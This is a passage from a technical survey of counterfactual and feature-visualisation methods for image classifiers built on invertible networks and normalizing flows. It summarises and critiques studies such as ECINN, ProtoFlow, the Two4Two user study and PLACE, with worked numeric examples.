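"Nearest" here refers to distance in latent space, which may be only weakly related to how different the images look. If the network was trained with cross-entropy alone, the boundary image might look just like the original, since Jacobsen and colleagues could replace such a network's class scores without changing what the image showed. The edit would then produce an adversarial example, an image whose predicted class has changed without a meaningful visible change. Later methods therefore rely on networks that also model the images.

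### Shifting a code by the difference between class means

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, take the direction of the edit from the training images instead of the head. They used networks trained with the loss of Ardizzone and colleagues, in which each class has a Gaussian with a learned centre μ. They group the training images by predicted class and average the codes in each group. To move an image from class p to class q, they add a multiple of the difference between the two averages, Δ:

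x̂ = f⁻¹(f(x) + αΔ)

They expect averaging to cancel properties that vary within a class, such as the background, and leave those that distinguish the classes.

Each image gets two counterfactuals. The first lies on the boundary between p and q, where

α₀ = −(w·z + b)/(w·Δ), with w = μ_q − μ_p and b = −w·(μ_p + μ_q)/2

The second uses α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2, which is meant to make the classifier predict q confidently. Suppose the centres are (0, 0) and (4, 0), so w = (4, 0) and b = −8. The code (1, 0) has a score of −4, which gives class p a probability of 98.2%. If Δ = (4, 2), then α₀ = 4/16 = 0.25 and the boundary code is (2, 0.5). With α₁ = 0.925, the code becomes (4.7, 1.85), and class q has a probability above 99.99%.

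The rule for α₁ is a heuristic. If α₀ is larger than 1.6, α₁ is smaller than α₀ and the latent code stops short of the boundary. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has no guarantee, but found that it worked in practice. Once the averages are available, a counterfactual takes one forward and one inverse pass, whereas one of the search methods they cite allows up to 1,000 classifier evaluations by default.

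The first test of the method used FakeMNIST, a dataset made by giving each MNIST digit a random new label and marking that label by turning one of ten pixels in the top left corner white. Only these ten of the 784 pixels depend on the class. The network made no mistakes on the test set, and its counterfactuals were correct. They moved the white pixel to the position for the new class and left the digit unchanged, and at the decision boundary the white pixel almost vanished.

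On ordinary MNIST, where the network's error was 0.85%, the method turned digits into other recognisable digits with the same slant and stroke width. On the celebrity faces of CelebA-HQ, Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four labels, with errors from 4.87% for lipstick to 14.38% for high cheekbones. Inception-V3, a conventional classifier trained on larger versions of the photographs, had an error 0.8 points higher on lipstick and up to 1.8 points lower on the other labels. The counterfactuals changed facial expressions and left hair and background much the same, but some looked unrealistic, especially when a mouth had to open or close.

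For the lipstick network, the counterfactual differed from the original across the whole face, and the pattern of differences closely resembled that for the heavy-makeup network. Hvilshøj and colleagues concluded that the lipstick network had learned to detect makeup in general. The images don't establish this, because Δ contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of faces, whether or not the head uses it. In the example with Δ = (4, 2), the second coordinate has no effect on the score but still changes the decoded image. People who wear lipstick in these photographs often wear other makeup too, so the average codes could reflect that makeup even if the head responded only to lips. Decoding the edit using only the part of Δ along w would remove this ambiguity.

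### Explaining a separate classifier

These formulas explain the invertible network's own decisions. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use a normalizing flow to explain a different classifier, which can be of any design and keeps its full accuracy. Let c(x) be the probability that this classifier gives to the target class. Following the gradient of c in pixel space usually produces an adversarial example whose difference from the original looks like noise. They take the steps in the flow's latent space instead:

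z ← z + λ ∇_z c(f⁻¹(z))

and stop when c exceeds a chosen confidence, usually 99%.

If J is the Jacobian of the flow's inverse, a small gradient step in latent space changes the image by about λJJᵀ∇c(x). Suppose an image has two pixels, and decoding multiplies changes in the first latent coordinate by 1 and in the second by 0.01. If the gradient of c with respect to the pixels is (1, 100), a step in pixel space changes almost only the second pixel, while a step in latent space changes the pixels in proportion to (1, 0.01), almost only the first.

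Dombrowski and colleagues assume that real images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. They prove that, for a well-fitted flow, the components of the step that lead away from this surface shrink to zero as the spread of images around the surface shrinks to zero. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee a realistic result for a particular image. Decoding suppresses unrealistic edits by shrinking movement away from the surface, but encoding then has to magnify movement in the same directions, which makes the flow ill-conditioned.

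They confirmed the effect on points along a spiral curve in three dimensions. Over 1,000 searches, the final point's median distance from the curve was 2.34 for steps in the original space and 0.01 for steps in latent space. They then explained four networks trained on images, using a Real NVP flow for MNIST and Glow for the rest.

| Images | Requested change | Accuracy of the explained network | Visible change |
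|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 to 9 | 99% | the gap at the top closes into a loop |
| CelebA faces | not blond to blond | 94% | mostly the hair |
| Chest X-rays | healthy to enlarged heart | 86% | the central region brightens |
| Shopping-centre video | more or fewer pedestrians | typical error of 0.63 people | pedestrians appear or turn into floor |

For the first three tasks they also trained support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, with accuracies of 92%, 85% and 70%. These put the latent-space counterfactuals in the target class more often than they did the adversarial examples. The training images most similar to the counterfactuals were also more likely to belong to the target class.

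Using the gradient makes the search faster. On the same flow for faces, Dombrowski and colleagues ran an earlier method by Zhao and others that tries perturbed latent codes instead of using the gradient. It took a median of 15 minutes per image and found a counterfactual in 438 of 500 attempts.

An adversarial example also tells us something about the classifier, since it proves that noise can change the decision. The latent-space search suppresses such edits, so its images show how the classifier responds to changes that are realistic under the flow. Someone who sees only these images could wrongly conclude that the blond-hair classifier responds to nothing but hair.

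### Samples and prototypes as evidence about a class

A network with a Gaussian for each class can also generate images without starting from an existing one. Decoding random codes drawn from a class's Gaussian shows what the model associates with that class.

Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, extend this idea with a 2024 network called ProtoFlow. It gives each class several Gaussians, called prototypes, and learns their centres μ, widths Σ and weights π. The probability of class y is

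p(y | x) = Σ_k π_{y,k} N(f(x); μ_{y,k}, Σ_{y,k}) / Σ_c Σ_k π_{c,k} N(f(x); μ_{c,k}, Σ_{c,k})

where c runs over the classes and k over the prototypes of each class. The boundaries between classes are generally curved, so the projection formula for a linear head doesn't apply. To inspect a prototype, one decodes its centre or random codes around it.

ProtoFlow reached 99.36% accuracy on MNIST at 0.535 bits per dimension, 91.54% on CIFAR-10 at 3.95, and 69.80% on CIFAR-100 at 5.03. Both CIFAR-10 figures are better than those of Ardizzone and colleagues' network with γ = 1. But ProtoFlow started from a flow already trained on ImageNet images and combined predictions for several altered copies of each test image, so the improvement may not come from the prototypes. ProtoFlow handles images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. On harder datasets of that size, its accuracy was 59.80% for 102 kinds of flower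 and 53.58% for breeds of pet. Carmichael and colleagues did not report ImageNet results, and they warn that those for the earlier design may not be reproducible.

Removing 78% of the prototypes from the CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a viewer who inspects every prototype will spend most of the time on ones that have little effect on accuracy.

The pictures also depend heavily on the training loss. Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10 with and without a consistency loss, which encourages the model to make the same prediction for two altered versions of an image. With this loss, the centres decoded to fairly clear pictures, but random codes decoded to noise unless they were close to a centre. Without it, the centres were blurry and uninformative, but random codes gave good images of the right class. Real images also had codes closer to the centres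 without the loss, which may explain why the random samples looked more realistic.

This comparison bears on a suggestion by Ardizzone and colleagues that their CIFAR-10 classifier relies on texture to recognise frogs. When they decoded random codes for the frog class, they got only textures. Part of the suggestion, that the network doesn't need a frog shape a person can recognise, follows from the network being bijective. Encoding one of these texture images returns the code it came from, so if that code is closer to the frog centre than to any other class centre, the network classifies the image as a frog.

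But this doesn't show that the visible texture causes the prediction. Most of what a viewer sees may come from the random values in the latent directions that the head doesn't use. The flow may also be bad at generating shapes from random codes, which seemed to lie away from the codes of real images.

Carmichael and colleagues show several classes, including frogs, for both versions of ProtoFlow. With the consistency loss, the random samples for the frog class were noise, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network recognises frogs by noise.

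Testing the texture claim requires changing real photographs. One could cut test images of frogs into patches and shuffle the patches, which preserves most of the texture but destroys the shape. If the network still recognised the frogs, and did so more often than it recognised shuffled images of other classes, the claim would be much better supported.

### A dataset that reveals what the classifier uses

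Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, created a dataset called Two4Two for which they could measure how much each property of an image matters to a classifier. A program draws two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs is always at the end of the spine, and the other is shifted inwards for Peeky and outwards for Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so leg position doesn't identify the animal between 0.48 and 0.52.

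The program can also vary the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background. In the ambiguous range, Peekies are more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour helps a classifier where the legs do not. Clear Peekies tend to have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies round ones, but in the ambiguous range block shape is unrelated to the class. Posture and background are unrelated to the class throughout.

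The classifier is an invertible network based on Glow, with 687 layers and 261 million parameters, trained both to classify the animals and to model the images. It has a linear head and an accuracy of 96.7%. Its counterfactuals are

x̃ = f⁻¹(z + αw)

and each step changes the score by exactly α‖w‖².

Sixt and colleagues redrew images with one property changed and compared the scores to find out what the network uses. The table shows how often the predicted class changed and the share of variation in the score changes that a straight-line fit explains. A share near zero means that changing the property shifts the score in no consistent direction.

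| Changed property | Predicted class changes | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

An edit perpendicular to w changes the image while the score stays fixed. To turn an arbitrary edit v into one, subtract its part along w:

v − (w·v/‖w‖²) w

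With w = (3, 4), the edit (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48). Adding this to the code (3, 4) gives (3.64, 3.52), and the score is still 20.

Most of the difference between two images in this latent space is perpendicular to w. When Sixt and colleagues redrew an image with a different background, the code moved at an average angle of 89.7° to w, and a move at exactly 90° would leave the score unchanged. The average angle was 88.5° for block shape, 85.3° for colour and 79.9° for leg position. Since cos 79.9° is about 0.18, even changing the leg position moves the code mainly in directions that don't affect the score.

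They also measured what changes along a counterfactual path, using a second network trained to read the properties from an image. Over a path that covers nearly the whole range of scores, the leg position changed by 0.66 on average, the block shape by 0.62, the animal's colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. The three properties that consistently influence the classifier change the most. But block shape changes almost as much as leg position, even though redrawing it altered the predicted class less than a tenth as often as redrawing the legs did. The size of a visible change is therefore a poor guide to how much the classifier depends on that property.

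### Whether people learn anything from the images

Sixt and colleagues then tested whether people could use the counterfactuals to find out what the network relies on. They compared the counterfactuals with a simple alternative, a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, ordered from those the network classified as Peekies with very high certainty to those it classified as Stretchies with very high certainty.

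A preliminary study with 50 participants tested whether this grid left room for improvement. Of the 43 who remained after seven were excluded for poor answers, 86% recognised leg position as relevant but only 49% recognised colour.

The main study had 240 participants, split equally into three groups that each saw a different kind of explanation. The first group saw the grid of ordinary images. The second saw a grid of the same size in which each row showed counterfactual versions of one image at five different scores. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's features. Each concept was illustrated by example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

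Sixt and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform. The participants were fluent in English, held an academic degree, and earned £11.45 an hour on average, including a bonus for each correct answer. They watched three instruction videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers replaced 145 people who failed a test twice or broke other rules. Of the 240 who finished, they excluded 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

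Each participant rated five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Property (correct answer) | Ordinary images, 71 people | Counterfactuals, 62 people | Concepts, 59 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
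| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Before collecting data, Sixt and colleagues registered the prediction that counterfactuals would do better than ordinary images. The overall difference of 3.7 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.441), though counterfactuals may still have a small advantage.

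The totals were similar, but the results differed between properties. The counterfactuals helped people recognise the importance of leg position (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033), but made them worse at judging the background (P = 0.033). These comparisons were not in the registered plan, although the P values are corrected for the number of tests. A general tendency to answer "relevant" after seeing counterfactuals would explain all three differences, but it would also have lowered the score for posture, which hardly differed.

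The written answers explain the mistakes about the background. In the counterfactual group, 29 people saw no change in the background and 21 saw one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. About 13 people in the group got this question wrong, so nearly all the errors came from people who had noticed a real change, since the edit had slightly altered the background along with everything else.

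Some participants made a different mistake when judging colour. They expected a relevant property to hold in every image, so a single red Peeky convinced them that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they saw, and better images alone would not correct their reasoning. Other participants recognised that colour could make a class more likely without determining it.

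The concept explanations did worse than guessing on every property. Many participants expected the highlighting to pick out just the relevant part of the animal. Highlighting a region also can't show a viewer whether its colour or its shape matters.

The task was easier in one important way than explaining a classifier of photographs, because participants received a list of five properties to judge. With photographs, somebody first has to think of the property that matters. Counterfactuals might be more useful for photographs because they can draw attention to something unexpected, but people would also find it harder to tell which small changes are irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on Two4Two would probably also do badly on natural images in which several properties occupy the same region.

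### Automatic scores for counterfactuals

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often judge counterfactuals by automatic scores. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) tested whether these scores identify good images. They compared ECINN with two methods that search for a counterfactual by gradient descent. One changes pixels directly and keeps the changes small. The other also uses an autoencoder to steer the image towards the target class. Judged by eye, ECINN's changes were much more realistic than those of either search, which often made small changes resembling adversarial examples.

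The table gives four scores, first for MNIST and then for the makeup label on CelebA-HQ. The autoencoder ratio (IM1) divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class. The FID uses features from a small classifier instead of the usual Inception network. The oracle score is the percentage of counterfactuals that a second, separately trained classifier puts in the same class as the first classifier does.

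| Score | Better if | Pixel search | Guided search | ECINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | lower | 16, 147 | 43, 344 | 99, 684 |
| Autoencoder ratio | lower | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.88, 1.03 |
| FID | lower | 50, 206 | 308, 484 | 91, 98 |
| Oracle | higher | 73%, 83% | 38%, 33% | 93%, 90% |

ECINN scores worst on pixel distance on both datasets, because a change that people can recognise alters more pixels than an adversarial one. It scores best on the autoencoder ratio on MNIST, but that ratio barely differs between methods on faces. The pixel search has the best FID on MNIST, and ECINN has the best FID on faces.

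An almost black image scored better than a legible 8 on IM2, another autoencoder-based metric. IM2 also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the pixel range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1], ECINN's IM2 became almost nine times as large for the same images. Comparing values from papers that use different scales can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods.

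The oracle score matched visual judgement most closely, but it depends on which second classifier is used as the oracle. The same pixel-search images scored 73% with one oracle and 48% with another trained on the rescaled data.

For datasets with several labels per image, Hvilshøj and colleagues propose training a separate classifier for each label and measuring how much each one's predictions change. By this measure, ECINN changed the artificial label on FakeMNIST and left the digit alone, while the other methods altered the digit. On faces, ECINN's makeup edits affected predictions of makeup, lipstick and attractiveness more than those of smiling and high cheekbones.

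The comparison has two weaknesses. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the scores partly reflect the difference between the networks, since ECINN explained its own invertible network while the searches explained a conventional classifier. They also developed ECINN, and the two scores they propose both favour it.

A more basic problem is that a second classifier can only test whether an image looks like the target class, not whether the edit reveals what the first classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that appears in many of the horse photographs. A faithful counterfactual would add or remove only the watermark. A second classifier that recognises the animal would classify this image differently from the first, so the explanation would get a low score. An edit that also changed the animal would score better but hide the first classifier's reliance on the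 watermark. The support vector machines that Dombrowski and colleagues used have the same limitation. Datasets such as FakeMNIST and Two4Two avoid it because researchers can compare the edit with a known or measured answer.

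## Adding an invertible network to a model that is already trained

Every invertible classifier that Mackowiak and colleagues trained on ImageNet made more errors than ResNet-50. One way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to leave an accurate classifier unchanged and train an invertible network on its features. The inverse then recovers those features rather than pixels, so producing an image requires a separate decoder.

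### Translating features into concepts

In most trained networks, a property such as colour affects many features, and each feature responds to several properties. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained an invertible network T to separate these properties. T turns the features φ = Φ(x) into a code z = T(φ) with the same number of values, divided into groups called factors. Each factor represents one concept, such as an animal's species, except for a residual factor that holds everything else. After someone edits a factor, T⁻¹ turns the code back into features that the rest of the trained network can process. Without an edit, T⁻¹ returns the original features, so the network's predictions stay the same.

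The user defines a concept with pairs of images that have it in common. For the concept "digit", a pair might show the same digit in two colours. Training makes all the factors follow a standard normal distribution. It also makes the two images' values in the shared factor strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.9, and their values in the other factors unrelated. The term in the loss for the shared factor is

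‖z_b − 0.9 z_a‖² / (1 − 0.9²)

Suppose the factor is a single number, equal to 2 for the first image. A value of 1.8 for the second image adds nothing to the loss, while a value of −1 adds 2.8²/0.19 ≈ 41. In a factor for a different concept, −1 would add only 1.

If there are too few suitable pairs, the user can provide two sketches instead, for example one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program then redraws the training images in both styles, which produces pairs that differ in roundness.

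Esser and colleagues first tested the method on autoencoders, because an autoencoder's decoder can show the result of an edit. They combined the species factor of one animal photograph with the residual factor of another. The decoded picture showed an animal of the first species facing the same way as the second animal. On fashion photographs, the same procedure gave one person another's appearance without changing their pose. Decoding points along a straight line between two of the autoencoder's original codes produced ghosting, but a straight line between the translated codes gave sensible pictures throughout.

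Properties that usually occur together are harder to separate. Using a version trained without pairs, Esser and colleagues moved the codes of celebrity faces in the average direction from beardless to bearded. This also changed the person's apparent gender in three of the four examples they show.

They then examined a digit classifier with 64 features and about 97% accuracy on coloured MNIST digits, and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, trained on animal faces. They changed one factor at a time in small random steps, translated each step back into features, and ran the classifier's remaining layers on the result. Changing the colour factor had almost no effect on the predicted digit, while changing the digit factor often altered it. The ResNet-50's prediction was insensitive to the greyscale factor but often changed with the roundness factor. The style-transfer program may have changed more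 than roundness, so this factor could include other aspects of texture.

These experiments left the classifiers unchanged, but the method didn't produce images from their features, because T⁻¹ can only return the features, and an ordinary classifier's features don't determine an image.

*EPIC* (2025) uses a simpler, linear version of this translation. It multiplies a classifier's features by an invertible matrix, trained so that each selected example image activates mainly one coordinate. The classifier's weights stay fixed and its predictions don't change.

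### Sampling what the features leave out

To show a classifier's features as images, a method has to supply the information that the classifier discarded. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, model this missing information with a second invertible network, again leaving the classifier unchanged. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on images. Its encoder E turns an image x into a short code a = E(x), and its decoder D turns the code back into an approximate image. For photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, the code has 128 values.
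2. Run the same image through the classifier up to the layer of interest and record the features φ.
3. Train a conditional invertible network t, which computes v = t(a; φ). It consists of affine coupling layers whose scale and shift networks receive φ as an extra input. Training maximises the density of the autoencoder's codes given the features, so that v follows a standard normal distribution whatever the features are.
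4. To visualise φ, draw a random v, compute a = t⁻¹(v; φ), and decode it to the picture D(a). Repeat with other values of v.

Suppose the autoencoder's code has two values, the colour of a ball and its horizontal position. The classifier's features determine that the colour is 0.7 but contain no information about the position. In the training images, the position has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A well-trained t⁻¹ gives a colour close to 0.7 every time and a position of 0.5 + 0.2v₂, where v₂ is one of the random values. For v₂ = −1, 0 and 1.5, the positions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Each picture shows one sharp ball instead of a blurred average over the possible positions.

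Because t is invertible, one can also compute v for a photograph, keep it fixed, and change only the features. Rombach and colleagues used this to study adversarial attacks on a ResNet-101. One attack made the network classify a Siamese cat as a mountain lion, although the photograph looked almost the same. They combined the v of the original photograph with the features of the attacked one and decoded the result. The pictures decoded from early layers' features changed little, but they gradually moved towards the wrong class as the features came from deeper layers.

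### What the samples showed at different depths

Rombach and colleagues compared their samples from AlexNet with pictures from a decoder trained directly on the features, of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox proposed in 2016. The table gives the FID (lower is better) for pictures of animals.

| AlexNet layer | Sampling with t | Direct decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolution | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
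| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

Sampling has a small advantage in the convolutional layer and a large one at the output, where the features leave most of the picture undetermined. But FID only measures whether a set of pictures resembles real ones. A generator that ignored the features and produced realistic pictures of random animals could also have a low FID, so the table doesn't show that the pictures match the features.

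Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several depths of FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that FaceNet discards most of the information in its last layers. The pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that has to recognise a person from any angle. Glasses remained visible in the average of the samples at every depth, so FaceNet seems to treat them as part of a person's identity.

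They also followed a small classifier, SqueezeNet, while it learned to recognise digits with random foreground and background colours. To measure what its features contained, they calculated how much of the variation in each property the features explained.

| Training steps | Digit explained by the features | Background colour explained by the features |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.6% | 38.4% |
| 36,000 | 36.1% | 2.8% |

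At 4,000 steps, the samples for one image had similar background colours but showed different digits. At 36,000 steps, nearly all the samples showed the right digit, in varying colours. The untrained network's features mostly reflected the background colour, so the shift towards the digit came from training.

Rombach and colleagues also tested whether ResNet-50 relies on texture, using the kind of altered photographs needed to test the earlier claim about frogs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on stylised images, in which texture is no longer a reliable clue to the class. Pictures made from the standard network's features showed the right kind of object when the input was a patch of pure texture, but the object was not recognisable when stylisation had removed a photograph's normal texture. Pictures made from the features of the network trained on stylised images kept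 the object's shape.

The decoder in this experiment was BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet pictures, and t was trained entirely on BigGAN's output. BigGAN tends to turn any code into a picture of some ImageNet object, so a complete animal in the output doesn't mean the features represented one. The comparison between the two classifiers is more informative, since both sets of features went through the same generator.

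### Reconstructing images from class scores without an invertible network

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that produces similar pictures without an invertible network. The generator, also based on BigGAN, receives only a classifier's 1,000 class scores and 120 random numbers, and produces a 64 × 64 pixel picture in one pass. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed, and a second network rates how real each picture looks and how well it matches the scores.

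They tested an ordinary ResNet-152, an Inception-V3, and a robust ResNet-152, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. The reconstructions preserved a surprising amount of colour, texture and background, given that the scores exist only to rank the classes. But they often lost exact positions, the number of objects and the difference between left and right. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images with the originals. They preferred the new method to the 2016 decoder in 87.5% of comparisons, and the robust network's reconstructions to the ordinary ResNet's in 76.5%.

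The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity, at 0.309 against 0.314 (lower is better). Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the older decoder's training, which minimised a very similar quantity.

Some of what the reconstructions show has no influence on the prediction. Adding the same constant to all 1,000 scores leaves every class probability unchanged, yet it altered the contrast and sharpness of reconstructions from the robust network. Teterwak and colleagues confirmed the connection by showing that brightening photographs shifted the robust network's scores. The scores therefore contain information about brightness, but the part stored in this common shift can't affect the classification.

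Changing the generator's random numbers while keeping the scores fixed mainly changed an object's pose, size and position, and sometimes mirrored the picture. This resembles sampling v, but the generator provides no direct way to compute the random numbers for a given photograph, so one can't hold a photograph's missing information fixed while changing its scores. Its training objective also doesn't directly penalise a lack of variety. A conditional flow that never varied the ball's position would assign very low density to most training images, whereas a generator can produce convincing pictures with the ball always in the same place. A property that stays constant across such a generator's samples is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier.

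### Recent models with a flow in a small latent space

Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2024), in *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, also combine an autoencoder with a flow, but they train the encoder, decoder and flow together, and the encoder and flow form the classifier. The encoder compresses a 256 × 256 pixel galaxy image to 32 numbers. The flow maps 24 of these to a code, and the codes form one Gaussian cluster per class. The other eight numbers are meant to hold information that doesn't depend on the class. To make a counterfactual, the method moves the code across the boundary to another class, inverts the flow, and decodes the result.

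The flow is trained with the information-bottleneck loss of Ardizzone and colleagues, with a trade-off weight of β = 3. This weight isn't directly comparable with those used on ImageNet, because the flow models 24 encoded values instead of all the pixels.

On 1,773 test images in ten classes, the model was about 80% accurate. It correctly classified 93% of round smooth galaxies but only 41% of disturbed ones. Cao and colleagues write that accuracy in the other classes was between 70% and 90%, but their detailed results list 54% for cigar-shaped galaxies and 63% for tight unbarred spirals. They did not train an ordinary classifier on the same images, so the effect of their design on accuracy is unknown.

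The counterfactuals changed the features an astronomer would expect. Round galaxies became elongated when the target was a cigar shape, and a central bulge distinguished the two kinds of edge-on galaxy. The counterfactuals were very similar to the originals, with a mean squared distance of 0.006 and a structural similarity of 0.96 (identical images score 1).

High similarity isn't always a good sign, though. Counterfactuals between different kinds of spiral galaxy looked almost the same, and Cao and colleagues explain that the encoder had already removed the fine spiral structure. The final pictures still look detailed because of how the researchers made them. They subtracted the decoder's reconstruction of the original from the decoded counterfactual, then added this difference to the original photograph:

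displayed image = x + (decoded counterfactual − decoded original)

Any spiral arms in the displayed image therefore come mainly from the photograph. This makes the image easier to read, but a viewer could wrongly assume that the classifier had access to those arms.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, leave the classifier untouched. Their method, PLACE, uses a separately trained classifier, an autoencoder, and a flow that estimates how likely an autoencoder code is for each class. All three stay fixed while a search adjusts the code. The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

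- how far the classifier's probability for the target class falls short of 55%
- the distance between the new code and the original one
- the negative log-density of the new code under the flow for the target class
- the visual difference between the decoded image and the original, measured by LPIPS.

Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with two earlier methods that also search an autoencoder's latent space. The task was to change an image of a celebrity so that a ResNet-34 with over 95% accuracy switched its prediction between smiling and not smiling. All three methods always reached the target class.

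| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Log-density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | 0.21 | 124 | −1,951 |
| CLARITY | 0.24 | 105 | −2,210 |
| REVISE | 0.95 | 443 | −1,909 |

According to the abstract, PLACE substantially improves log-density. This is true on MNIST, where PLACE scored −121 against −134 and −136, but REVISE scored higher on faces. REVISE also had by far the worst FID and LPIPS on faces, so codes with a high density evidently didn't always decode to realistic images. The density comparison favours PLACE in any case, because the score comes from the same flow that guides its search.

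Both models keep the flow's input small, which also limits the computation needed for training. *LeapFactual* (2025) makes counterfactuals with flow matching, which trains a network to move points gradually from one distribution to another. It reports that the computation needed rises significantly when the latent space has many dimensions, as it does in a normalizing flow on images.

### Checking the decoded image against the classifier

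Leaving the classifier unchanged preserves its accuracy, but the image then depends on a separately trained decoder, which can add plausible details that the classifier never encoded. An autoencoder can also remove details that the classifier did encode. The one used by Rombach and colleagues compresses 49,152 pixel values to 128 numbers, and any detail lost in that step can reappear in a sample only if the decoder happens to add it.

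One proposed way to deal with invented detail is to compare many images sampled from the same features. The features preserve whatever stays constant across the images, while whatever changes is information the classifier discarded. If a ball is always red but appears in different places, the features contain its colour but not its position.

The rule is sensible, but it depends on how well t has learned the distribution. Rombach and colleagues say that their probabilistic approach guarantees correct pictures, which would be true only if the fit were perfect. A property can also stay constant because something else predicts it. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder often coloured grass green from features that contained only edge directions. A sampler trained on the same photographs might make grass green every time, although the features contain no measurement of colour.

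A direct check is to run the decoded image x̂ through the classifier again and compare its features with the ones it was supposed to show:

‖Φ(x̂) − φ‖ / ‖φ‖

The result needs two baselines. One is the same distance for the autoencoder's reconstruction D(E(x)), which shows how much error comes from the autoencoder alone. The other is the distance for a different photograph of the same class. If the samples are no closer than that photograph, they illustrate the class but not these features. Comparing the predicted classes is also useful, because a small change in the features can greatly alter the head's output and a large one may not alter it at all.

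The methods differ widely in how far they report such a check.

| Work | Explained classifier | Source of the picture | Result of classifying the decoded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esser and colleagues | untouched | no pictures from classifier features | not applicable |
| Rombach and colleagues | untouched | autoencoder or BigGAN | no figures for the samples |
| Teterwak and colleagues | untouched | generator trained on class scores | same class for about half of correctly classified images |
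| *FeatInv* | untouched | diffusion model | top-five predictions match in at least 94% of cases for two recent networks |
| Cao and colleagues | trained with the flow | jointly trained decoder | not reported |
| Lenkiewicz and colleagues | untouched | autoencoder | target class in all cases |

Teterwak and colleagues' results show that reconstructions can't be judged by appearance alone. They reconstructed 500 images from 50 classes and classified the reconstructions. When the original had been classified correctly, the reconstruction received the same class only 54% of the time with the robust network and 49.3% with the ordinary ResNet. For misclassified originals, the figures fell to 35% and 29.9%, although the reconstructions looked about as good. Teterwak and colleagues took that visual quality as a sign that misclassification comes from badly placed decision boundaries and not from faulty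 features. Their conclusion is doubtful because about two thirds of these reconstructions no longer produce the prediction they are supposed to explain.

*FeatInv* did much better, but it started from features that still had a spatial layout, which contain far more information than class scores. Matching the top five predictions is also easier than matching the first. Even with spatial features, the paper reports only that the cosine similarity between the original and re-encoded features was above 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of up to about 55°. Features averaged over all positions gave clearly worse reconstructions.

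PLACE runs the classifier on the decoded image at every step of the search, so reaching the target class is a condition for success and not an independent test. For the galaxy model, the check should cover both the decoded image and the displayed one, because adding the difference to the photograph creates a new image that the classifier might place in another class.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the features contain every detail visible in the image, because different images can have the same features. Re-encoding catches details that contradict the features, but it misses invented details that don't change the features.

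One can test whether the classifier encodes a particular detail by changing that detail in the image and measuring how much the features change. Rombach and colleagues did this for FaceNet by editing glasses, gender, hair colour, beard, age and smile in decoded faces. The features were particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. This supports their interpretation of the glasses more directly than the samples do, because it shows that FaceNet's output changes when the glasses are edited.
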